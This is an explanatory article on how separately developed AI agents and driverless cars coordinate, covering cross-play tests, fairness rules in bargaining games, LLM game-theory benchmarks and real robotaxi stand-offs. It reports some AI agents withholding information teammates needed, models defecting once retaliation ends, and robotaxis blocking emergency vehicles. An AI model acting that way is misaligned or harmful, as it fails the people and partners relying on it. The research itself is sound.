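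Weaker models struggle to form conventions during play, even with revision. In the simple test-time kitchen, GPT-5.5's programs averaged 127 in self-play but 33 in cross-play. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 149 in self-play and 95 in cross-play.

The effect of the choice of games is less clear. Chirra and colleagues did not run their agents on the nine small games, where newer models don't always do well. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose its moves directly in Cat and Dog, it usually relied on the light. But when it wrote programs in one go for the simple kitchen with a button, the programs averaged 130 in both self-play and cross-play, with no sign of clashing codes.

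Several things could explain the contrast. Pressing the button loses a quarter of what a correct dish earns, while showing the animal loses half of what a correct guess earns, so the safe option is more attractive in the kitchen. Chirra and colleagues' instructions also warned against private conventions, and writing a whole program may encourage a model to think through both roles. Having Sol write programs for Cat and Dog, with and without the warning, would help separate these explanations.

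## When the parties prefer different conventions

The coding agents' games gave both players the same score, as most cross-play tests do, but safety conventions often burden one party more than the other. At a junction, one vehicle must wait for the other. If two companies' agents must check each other's large payments, one company may pay for most of the checks. Each developer can want a convention and still prefer one in which the other developer's agents wait.

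Suppose a large robot from one firm and a small robot from another regularly meet at a narrow doorway. The large robot is slow to stop and start again, so it gains more from going first than the small one does. In each cell of the table, the large robot's payoff comes first.

| | Small robot waits | Small robot goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Large robot goes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Large robot waits** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

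In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study a game with these payoffs. They call it a bargaining problem, meaning it has several equilibria in which neither side can gain unless the other loses, and the two sides prefer different ones.

Self-interest alone can cause a clash here. The large robot should go if it thinks the chance that the small one will wait is above 1/3. The small robot should wait only if it thinks the chance that the large one will go is above 2/3. If each robot thinks the other is equally likely to go or wait, both go and neither gains anything.

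### Three fairness rules for one doorway

The developers might try to avoid this by training their robots to follow a fair rule instead of their own interests. But several rules are reasonable, and they lead to different choices. One rule picks the outcome with the greatest total payoff. Another picks the outcome that is best for whoever does worse. A third, which the mathematician John Nash proposed, picks the outcome with the highest product of the two payoffs. The table also includes the expected payoffs of a coin toss that both robots can see.

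| | Large robot | Small robot | Total | Worse-off robot | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large robot first | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Small robot first | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| Shared coin toss | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |

A fair coin is also the best coin under the product rule. If the large robot goes first with probability *p*, the product is

(2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p²

which is highest at *p* = ½. The robots have to see the same coin, though. If each tossed its own, they would clash half the time and average only 1.5 and 0.75.

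If the large robot follows the greatest-total rule and the small one follows the worse-off rule, both go and get nothing. If they swap rules, each waits for the other, and they are stuck.

Stastny and colleagues argue that this disagreement arises because the game is asymmetric. If the two outcomes were worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), a shared coin toss would give each robot 2.5 on average and satisfy every rule that treats the parties alike. Fairness rules can also rule out unreasonable demands. With outcomes of (15, 10) and (1, 11), a developer could insist on the second, but no impartial rule would justify it. In the doorway game, there is a reasonable argument for each outcome.

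### Agents trained on different rules

Stastny and colleagues tested this with two training methods. In LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), an agent accounts for how changes to its policy will affect the other agent's learning. The other method, a form of tit-for-tat, takes a fairness rule as input. It trains one policy that follows the rule and another that punishes, then switches to punishment when the partner seems to cheat.

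Two of the four environments, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a grid game about collecting coins, were social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains from defecting in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. Separately trained agents usually cooperated in both environments.

The other two environments were a repeated version of the doorway game and a new coin game with unequal gains. In the coin game, the players must reach a shared coin together to collect it, and it is worth more to one of them. Each player can also collect coins of its own colour by itself. Always taking the shared coin gives the greatest total reward. A rule that also penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged player sometimes take its own coin as compensation.

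In these games, cooperation fell slightly when separately trained agents followed the same fairness rule, and sharply when they followed different ones. LOLA has no fairness rule to set, but its training runs still settled on different outcomes in the doorway game, so agents from separate runs often clashed. In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agents also sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

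### Agents that can switch rules

Stastny and colleagues then gave the tit-for-tat agents a list of acceptable rules. An agent starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following another rule on the list, the agent draws again instead of punishing. It still punishes behaviour that fits none of the rules. Stastny and colleagues call such policies norm-adaptive.

If both robots in the repeated doorway game accept both rules and redraw at random after each clash, they match half the time, so they lose one round on average before they first agree. In the experiments, coordination failed only when the two lists had no rule in common.

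The next table gives results for the coin game with unequal gains. A score of 0 means cooperation failed, and 1 is the best score under one of the rules. The rows and columns are the two players' roles.

| | Total | Equality | Either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either rule** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents preferring total and equality clashed severely in one arrangement (a score of 0.12) but hardly at all when their roles were reversed (0.92). A likely reason is that they clash only when the disadvantaged agent expects compensation that the other won't allow. In the first arrangement, making one agent flexible raised the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

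Flexibility can be exploited, however. A flexible agent ends up following the equality rule whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Return to the doorway, and suppose that each developer can build a robot that insists on going first or one that accepts either order. Two flexible robots use each order half the time. Leaving out the rounds lost before they agree, the payoffs are:

| | Small robot insists | Small robot is flexible |
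|---|---|---|
| **Large robot insists** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Large robot is flexible** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

Each developer does best by insisting if the other is flexible and being flexible if the other insists. The equilibria are again (4, 1) and (2, 2), so the developers disagree just as their robots did. Flexibility is still a safe fallback, since it guarantees the large robot 2 and the small robot 1.

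Stastny and colleagues prove that no policy can escape this trade-off entirely. Suppose the large robot follows the greatest-total rule, the small one follows the worse-off rule, and each rule is an equilibrium when both robots follow it. The large robot can't earn more than 2 from the clash. If it could, it would also gain by switching to the greatest-total rule when both were supposed to follow the worse-off rule, so the worse-off rule would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the small robot can't earn more than 1. An agent that does better than this with partners who follow the rival rule can be exploited by some partner.

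These were small games, and the agents knew each other's payoffs. Real companies may not reveal how much a delay costs them, and would have a reason to exaggerate it.

### Diplomacy without messages

The board game Diplomacy is a larger test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and all move at once. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help. In the no-press version, players can't talk, so they have to form alliances through their moves. A player can order a unit to support someone else's attack, but the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly.

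*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. DORA easily beat top human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the players have nothing to gain from cooperating. The results were different in the seven-player game, where the researchers tested DORA against SearchBot, an earlier program that learned from human games. They placed a single copy of one agent among six copies of the other, so an agent as good as the rest would score about 14.3 per cent.

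| Single agent | Six other players | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |

SearchBot's score of 1.1 per cent could mean that it was weaker, that its habits didn't match the other players', or both. The two DORA runs are better evidence about habits, because they used the same method and each did badly among copies of the other. If they had differed only in strength, the stronger one should have scored above 14.3 per cent.

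Another agent started from human games and then improved through self-play. It scored 36.3 per cent among SearchBots but only 3.2 per cent among DORAs, so what counted as good play depended on the other players.

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the agent close to human habits throughout training. Their agent, Diplodocus, maximises

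u(π) − λ D(π, τ)

where u is the expected score of its policy π, and τ is a policy that imitates people. D measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how much that matters. In training, Diplodocus practised with players who had a range of values of λ, so some stayed close to human play and others mainly sought a high score. It used a low λ for its own moves, which let it play strongly while expecting others to behave like people.

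In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one AI agent and six humans. Among players with at least five games, two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, while DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people. Starting from human games had not been enough, because ordinary self-play gradually moved the agents away from human habits.

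The method requires a record of a population's existing habits to imitate, and two companies whose robots meet in a new kind of building would not have one.

### How language models handle conflicting interests

Language models are trained on a great deal of human text, and some handle partly opposed interests well. For example, Aharon and colleagues found that GPT-oss-120B played the Bargaining Table game cooperatively from either side. Results across many models are less encouraging.

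*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks, with each model playing against a copy of itself. When both players wanted the same match, they reached the best joint outcome 80 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 47 per cent in scenarios based on the Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to match but prefer different matches. Two players choosing at random would match half the time. The best model in these scenarios, Claude 4.5 Opus, reached 68 per cent. People also match less often when their payoffs differ even slightly.

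Disagreement about fairness doesn't explain the low score. The scenarios were all symmetric, and the three fairness rules always picked the same outcomes except in the game of Chicken, where the worst outcome occurs if neither side gives way. The models did better in Chicken, at 77 per cent.

Two copies of a model that prefer different conventions will clash if each chooses its own favourite. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that each was playing a copy of itself, once and without messages, and compared their scores with an equilibrium in which the players randomise independently. When matches are worth (3, 2) and (2, 3), each player in that equilibrium chooses its favourite 60 per cent of the time. The players match 48 per cent of the time and average 1.2 points each.

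GPT-5.6 Luna beat this kind of baseline, though by less than in games with no conflict over which match to choose. Several small open models did far worse than the baseline. Gemma 4 e4B scored −0.88 in the Battle of the Sexes, on a scale where 0 is the baseline and −1 is the worst possible outcome.

Players who prefer different conventions can still coordinate if both use labels such as "player A" and "player B" in the same way. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older open models play the game for 50 rounds. When copies of a model had to answer without reasoning first, the pairs that coordinated nearly always chose player A's favourite, even though player B knew it preferred the other option. Player A's favourite was also listed first, so the order may have mattered more than the role. When the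 models reasoned before choosing, player B started choosing its own favourite, and the pairs coordinated less often.

### Whether the models share a norm of cooperation

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so cooperating isn't a convention. It can become one over many rounds, because each player can do well by cooperating for as long as the other does. Models from different developers would still need compatible rules about when to cooperate and how to respond to a defection.

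Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models' scores in coordination games were fairly similar, from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The next table shows how often some of the models cooperated after seeing their partner's last move.

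| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Most of the cooperative models cooperated when the other player did and stopped after the other player defected. This protects them from exploitation but makes mistakes hard to recover from. If these rates held after both players had defected, at least one of two copies of Claude Opus 4.6 would cooperate in the next round about 9 per cent of the time. For two copies of Gemini 3 Flash, the figure is below 1 per cent.

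The models also differed in the last of ten rounds, when the partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro had cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round, but never cooperated in the tenth. A test that stopped before the final round would have missed this difference.

A developer's earlier models were poor predictors of how its later ones behaved. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. A company could therefore change how its agents behave towards other companies' agents just by updating the model.

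The exact gaps between models are hard to interpret because the models did not all face the same kind of opponent. Sixteen models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another, but nine larger ones, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. This may explain part of the difference between 1.5 and 71.5 per cent.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired their four models with one another. Three of them cooperated in every round with copies of themselves when they answered without reasoning first. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, usually defected, and cooperation collapsed whenever one of the others played with it. The three models also stopped cooperating when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect".

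Giving agents the same goal does not guarantee that they will act on it. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026), ten copies of a model were told to maximise the group's revenue, and each held information that the others needed. Sharing it carried no penalty. Groups of o3 agents completed only 17 per cent as many tasks as a simple program that always shared, compared with 79 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When software answered every request for information automatically, the o3 groups reached 95 per cent, so most of the loss came from agents holding information back, even though they could send messages.

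### Changing the interaction instead of the agents

A platform or regulator can't control every developer's training, so it may be easier to change the conditions under which agents meet. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several ways to do this in four social dilemmas. Six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, played in every combination. Each model's instructions were to maximise its own points.

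Without any changes, the five newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, often cooperated. The researchers then tried four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80 per cent chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners but can see records of past play.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them, knowing in advance how it will act.
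- **Contracts:** players can agree to pay one another depending on what each does.

In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. When the game repeats, with a 0.8 chance of another round after each one, cooperating for as long as the partner does earns an average total of 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points. Defecting from the start against a partner who then never cooperates again earns 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. A contract can make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. If a defector must give the other player 1.5 points, cooperating earns 2 instead of 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector.

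Mediation can provide a safe fallback. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then earns 2 instead of the 1 from defecting if the partner also delegates, and the same as defecting if the partner doesn't.

The table gives average scores over the four games, where 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

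| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, longer chain of records | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all four mechanisms, although for reputation with only the partner's own record they prove this for a weaker kind of equilibrium. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium, so the mechanisms turn a dilemma into a coordination problem in which agents still have to expect one another to choose the better equilibrium.

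Reputation may have done so badly because the players had no shared rule for judging whether a recorded defection was selfish or a fair punishment. *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde) suggests this as one cause, along with the difficulty of reading long histories. Mediation and contracts avoided much of the problem of judging defections because the players proposed terms and voted on them before each game. That is a form of communication, so the higher scores under mediation and contracts don't show what strangers could achieve without communicating. Cobben and colleagues also found mediation the most helpful of the five changes they tested.

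The conflict over who gains more continued under contracts. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. In the doorway game, a contract could let the large robot go first and pay the small one for waiting. Any payment between 1 and 2 would leave both better off than if the small robot went first, but the two firms would still have to agree on the amount.

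Tewolde has also tested whether agents cooperate more when they learn how similar they are to a partner. They generally did, but random similarity scores had about the same effect as scores from a meaningful test.

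## Vehicles from separate makers: yielding, stopping and deadlock

Traffic is the most concrete case of separately built agents having to act safely together. In Austin, Texas, driverless taxis from Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox already share the streets. The law sets which side of the road they all drive on, so no company has to guess. It gives less guidance when two cars meet on a street with room for one, or when several reach a junction together. Engineers also have to decide how far their vehicle should move out of the way and how much to leave to the other vehicle.

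### Sharing a correction between two vehicles

Suppose two delivery robots are heading straight for each other and will meet in 3 seconds. To pass without touching, they need a sideways gap of 0.6 metres by then, so the gap has to grow by 0.2 metres per second.

In the simplest method, each robot assumes that the other will keep its current speed and direction. Each therefore makes the whole correction, moving to its own right at 0.2 metres per second, and together they produce twice the gap they need. At the next update, each robot detects that the other is moving aside and calculates that it can go straight again. This puts them back on a collision course, and both swerve again, as people sometimes do when they meet in a corridor.

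Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha (2008), in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation*, solved this by having each robot make half the correction. Their method starts from the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would make a robot collide if the other robot kept its present velocity. A robot moving at velocity v_A may choose a new velocity v only if

2v − v_A lies outside the velocity obstacle

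The new velocity is then halfway between the current one and one that would avoid the collision unaided.

In the example, the robot's sideways speed is 0 and a speed of 0.2 would be enough by itself, so it chooses 0.1. The other robot does the same in the opposite direction, which gives the required difference of 0.2. At the next update, the robot could go straight only if 2 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1 lay outside the velocity obstacle. But −0.1 is the other robot's sideways velocity, so matching it would lead to a collision. Both robots keep their sideways speed of 0.1 and pass smoothly.

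*Reciprocal n-Body Collision Avoidance* (van den Berg, Guy and colleagues, 2011) extended the idea to crowds. For each pair of robots on a collision course, the method finds the smallest change in their relative velocity that would keep them apart for a set time, and assigns half of that change to each robot. Each robot then picks the velocity closest to its preferred velocity that respects these limits for all its neighbours.

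The guarantee holds only if both robots use the method. Suppose the oncoming robot ignores everyone. The reciprocal robot first moves aside at 0.1 metres per second. If it updates once a second, it speeds up to 0.175 and then 0.25, each time going halfway to the speed that would now be enough. By the time they meet, it has moved 0.1 + 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.525 metres, too little to avoid contact. With ten updates a second, it would make almost all of the correction in time. A robot that always makes the whole correction is safe with a partner that ignores it, but it wavers when it meets a copy of itself.

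The two robots must also pass on compatible sides. If they are slightly off-centre, both calculate that the same way round is shorter. If they are exactly head-on, both ways are equally short, and the robots are in the same position as the swerving robots in the corridor.

### What published rules settle

Under the international collision regulations of 1972, two power-driven vessels meeting head-on each turn to starboard (right) and pass on each other's port side. Turning to port would work just as well if every vessel did it. Because the rule is published, the two crews don't need to have spoken or trained together.

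When two such ships are on crossing courses, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed. The ship with priority may manoeuvre once it is clear that the other isn't giving way, and it must do so once the other can no longer prevent a collision alone. The regulations therefore provide a convention and a fallback, and specify when to switch between them. But they also call for "early and substantial action", which two programmers could turn into quite different distances.

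Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model for self-driving cars, uses formulas instead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its minimum distance behind another car is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, during which it may accelerate by up to a, and then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest the front car might brake.

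Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The minimum distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

A car that keeps this distance doesn't need the car in front to follow the same model, so the rule is close to a safe fallback. But B is an assumption about how hard another manufacturer's car can brake. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance is 45.4 metres, and a rear car keeping the original distance is 5 metres too close.

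Differences between manufacturers matter more when cars change lanes. Under the model, a car may not cut in so closely that the car behind loses its safe distance. A developer who assumed B = 6 would calculate that distance as 32 metres, so its car might move in 35 metres ahead of a car that needs 40.4 metres. The car behind would then have to brake.

The model also includes the rule that right of way is "given, not taken", meaning that a car with priority must still avoid a car that fails to yield. This rule helps prevent collisions, but it doesn't determine which car should go first if both hold back.

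Airliners settle this kind of question by exchanging messages through a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which directs pilots to climb or descend. When two units detect a threat, the first to select a direction signals the other not to select the same one. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification number reverses its selection. Even with communication, the system relies on an arbitrary rule fixed in advance to break ties.

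Vehicles with compatible collision-avoidance systems can still collide if their operators follow different rules. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the collision-avoidance system TCAS issued an instruction to climb to the crew of a Russian airliner and an instruction to descend to the crew of a cargo plane. The airliner's crew instead followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend, while the cargo crew followed TCAS. The planes collided, killing 71 people.

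### Different driving systems in one simulation

In *COSAFE* (November 2026), Wang, Lu and colleagues simulated cars running different driving systems on the same roads. The simulation had 46 routes, each with two to eight automated cars on overlapping paths, along with other vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. Roughly equal numbers of the automated cars ran each of three research systems, TCP, LMDrive and UniAD.

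The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor for violations, with a maximum of 100. The mixed fleet scored 55.16 and got full marks on 30.43 per cent of routes. With a roadside unit coordinating the cars, the score rose to 83.00 and the share of routes with full marks rose to 52.17 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also tested fleets in which every car ran the same system, and these tests cast doubt on the idea that mixing the systems caused the poor results. The table compares these fleets with the mixed fleet. Only the last column includes the roadside unit.

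| | TCP only | LMDrive only | UniAD only | Average of the three | Mixed | Mixed, with roadside unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 71.35 | 64.47 | 35.19 | 57.0 | 55.16 | 83.00 |
| Routes with full marks | 50.0% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 29.7% | 30.4% | 52.2% |
| Collisions | 21 | 15 | 142 | 59.3 | 51 | 9 |
| Failures to obey stop signals | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 4 | 0 |
| Deadlocks | 4 | 10 | 9 | 7.7 | 6 | 2 |
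| Other stalls | 4 | 24 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 6 |

The mixed fleet scored only about 2 points below the average of the three single-system fleets. It had more stalls than that average, but fewer collisions and deadlocks. The small difference in score may come from the scoring method, which multiplies together the penalties of all the automated cars on a route, so one car's bad driving can lower the score for all of them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that cars with different systems clash more than cars with the same one.

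#### How caution leads to deadlock

Wang and colleagues illustrate deadlock with two cars whose paths cross at a junction without signals. Each car's safety system takes over and brakes, avoiding a collision. Each car then waits for the other to clear the road ahead, so neither moves.

Identical software doesn't prevent deadlock. A fleet running only Autoware, an open-source driving system, had 2 collisions but 21 deadlocks. Making each car more cautious on its own can also make deadlocks more common. ARGUS, an earlier safety system, takes control of a single car when it predicts danger. Wang and colleagues added it to fleets running TCP, UniAD and a fourth system, VAD. Across the three fleets, collisions fell from 296 to 61, while deadlocks rose from 14 to 40.

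The roadside unit detects deadlocks by finding cars that have stopped without a good reason and are blocking one another. It gives priority to the car that would reach the shared stretch of road first, and stores that decision so the cars don't keep swapping priority.

Wang and colleagues tried simpler ways of choosing paths for the cars in the TCP fleet to find out how much the coordination mattered. In every row after the first, a roadside unit still combined the cars' sensor data and identified dangers.

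| How the paths were chosen | Driving score | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, no roadside unit | 71.35 | 21 | 4 |
| Best path for each car separately | 57.25 | 82 | 1 |
| Random waiting after a conflict | 71.78 | 26 | 8 |
| Priority by expected arrival | 82.96 | 18 | 2 |
| All paths chosen together | 92.42 | 2 | 1 |

Choosing the best path for each car separately was worse than not intervening, even though the choices drew on shared information. Random waiting, which can break a deadlock between two players in a simple game, hardly changed the score. Giving priority by expected arrival did much better, and separate manufacturers could in principle adopt such a rule in advance. Their cars would still have to agree on which one would arrive first, and that is harder without shared sensor data.

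The full remedy relies on communication. Each car sends the roadside unit its position, planned path and sensor data in a common format, and follows a replacement path if the unit sends one. The system can tolerate some lost messages. The TCP fleet still scored 90.27 when 30 per cent of the unit's messages were lost, and 83.05 when messages arrived half a second late. A larger obstacle may be getting rival companies to let the same outside system steer their cars.

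Communication didn't eliminate deadlocks either. When cars were already too close for any forward path to work, the roadside unit sent them all a brake command, because its options didn't include reversing. In the VAD fleet, the unit cut collisions from 133 to 6, but deadlocks rose from 1 to 5.

### When stopping helps and when it blocks the road

A driverless car that cannot continue safely usually falls back on what engineers call a minimal risk condition. It slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. The reasoning is that a car is less likely to hit anything if it moves less, which also assumes that everyone else can cope with a stationary car. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) reviews public reports of what happened when driverless cars did this.

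That assumption is reasonable when a car stops because of a mechanical fault or because bad weather has blocked its sensors, and other drivers can see it and get past. It is weaker when they don't expect the car to stop. A crash report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes a Waymo that stopped at a junction in San Mateo, California, in October 2025 because the traffic lights were out. Another car hit it from behind, though nobody reported an injury.

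Stopping can also hurt people far from the original danger. In March 2026, a Waymo on its way to pick up a passenger blocked an ambulance that was responding to a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo and emergency officials confirmed this, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). Tandon and colleagues list other cases in which robotaxis delayed buses and trams, or pulled over in a storm and partly blocked a ramp. They don't give a rate, and they note that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently.

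A stop that is harmless when one car makes it can be a serious problem when many cars stop at once. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. In December 2025, a power cut in the city knocked out traffic lights and mobile networks. Waymo's cars call for remote guidance at dead traffic lights, as Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) explains, and many stopped and blocked the road.

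The autonomous vehicle expert Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was "an operational management failure", because the company could not handle so many requests for help at once. Tandon and colleagues mention a team of 70 remote operators on duty at a time. With that many operators, if 1,000 cars stopped together and each needed two minutes of an operator's attention, the last would wait nearly half an hour.

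Some of the stranded robotaxis were also blocking one another. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, operators may have to free certain cars before others can move, which is difficult if they treat each car as a separate case. The problem has recurred on a smaller scale. On 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks display and blocked it for hours, KQED reported.

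Stopping is therefore a safe fallback only in some settings. In the corridor game, the result was acceptable even if both robots slowed down. On a street with room for one car, stopping works only if the other car can then get past or back away. If both stop and wait, someone has to intervene.

### Encounters between driverless cars

Cars from different makers yield differently. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, studied recordings of Waymo and Lyft test cars at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. They measured the time between one vehicle leaving the point where two paths crossed and the next vehicle arriving there. When an automated car crossed after a human driver, the average was 5.33 seconds for Waymo and 7.35 seconds for Lyft. When both drivers were human, the average was 4.08 seconds in the Waymo recordings and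 4.68 seconds in the Lyft recordings.

Part of the difference may come from location, since Lyft recorded only in Palo Alto and Waymo in six cities. Even so, a car tuned to one maker's timing might mistake a long pause by another maker's car for yielding. The recordings can't show whether this happens, because every encounter in the study involved at least one human driver.

#### Cars from one fleet

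Most documented stand-offs between driverless cars involve only Waymos. Someone filmed one such stand-off in July 2024. DM News' *Two Waymo Robotaxis Get Stuck Head-to-Head on San Francisco Side Street* describes another clip, without giving its date, in which two Waymos meet on a street with room for one car, much as in Hayler and colleagues' Narrow Tunnel game. The cars repeatedly tried to edge past each other and took far longer than human drivers would have.

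A better-documented case occurred on 6 December 2025 on a dead-end street in San Francisco. Two Waymo cars made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn, according to the company's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. A third Waymo coming the other way also stopped, apparently because it detected them, and residents couldn't drive out. KGO's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that a Waymo employee came to deal with the blockage.

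Miami New Times describes a similar video from Miami Beach, in which two Waymos sit motionless at a junction while traffic builds up behind them. As with the Autoware fleet, the cars in these stand-offs came from a single developer, so incompatible rules from rival developers can't explain why they got stuck.

#### Cars from different companies

The evidence on encounters between companies is thin and comes mainly from videos and photos on social media. Three cases from Austin stand out.

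In February 2026, a driverless Tesla swerved to avoid an oncoming Waymo that appeared to cross the yellow lines as it turned onto the road. This account, from *Tesla Driverless Robotaxi Avoids Collision With Waymo As Autonomous Rivals Cross Paths* (Shaikh, 2026), relies on a video that an influencer shared. Waymo did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

In early November, a passenger in a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, posted photos of a Waymo stopped nose to nose with it. The passenger said the Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane while a second Waymo came up behind, leaving the Cybercab stuck between them (Alvarez, 2026, *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*).

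If these accounts are accurate, the Waymo failed to keep to the right in each case. Both companies' cars are supposed to follow that rule, so neither case began with the companies choosing different rules. The February case is closer to a test of whether one car can avoid a collision without the other's help, which the Tesla apparently did.

The third case looks more like a failure to coordinate. In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab stuck on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. According to *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a report on the video by the Chinese technology site 快科技, the person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward. The Cybercab tried reversing to let the other car through, but repeated moves back and forth didn't clear the road.

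Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls the incident the first filmed three-way stand-off between robotaxis from different companies, and argues that such cars learned to deal with human drivers and are now meeting machines that behave differently. This explanation is plausible, but neither account of the incident includes the companies' records of what each car detected or planned. The Waymo may have misread the Cybercab's retreat, or there may have been too little room. Three cars from the same company might also have got stuck.

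## Written rules, common standards and tests across developers

The companies whose robotaxis blocked one another in Austin could have agreed in advance which car reverses on a narrow street. Developers of other kinds of agents can also settle such questions beforehand. The table lists ways to do this, starting with the one that requires developers to share the least.

| What developers share | What it settles | What it leaves open | Do agents still converge unaided? |
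|---|---|---|---|
| A training method | Many situations that nobody listed | Ties between equally good policies | Yes, under the usual terms of zero-shot coordination |
| A short principle | When to avoid arbitrary codes | Who acts when only one agent can | Mostly |
| A full written convention | Arbitrary choices, such as who yields | Situations outside the text, and partners who don't use it | No, they follow a common rule |
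| A message protocol | How agents exchange proposals | What the proposals mean, and whether agents keep their word | No, they communicate |

Hayler and colleagues proposed coordination-friendly definitions in the form of short principles. These led text agents to the safe option in Cat and Dog, but left some agents deadlocked at a bridge where one player had to go first. A written convention could prevent this deadlock with one arbitrary rule, such as "player 1 crosses first".

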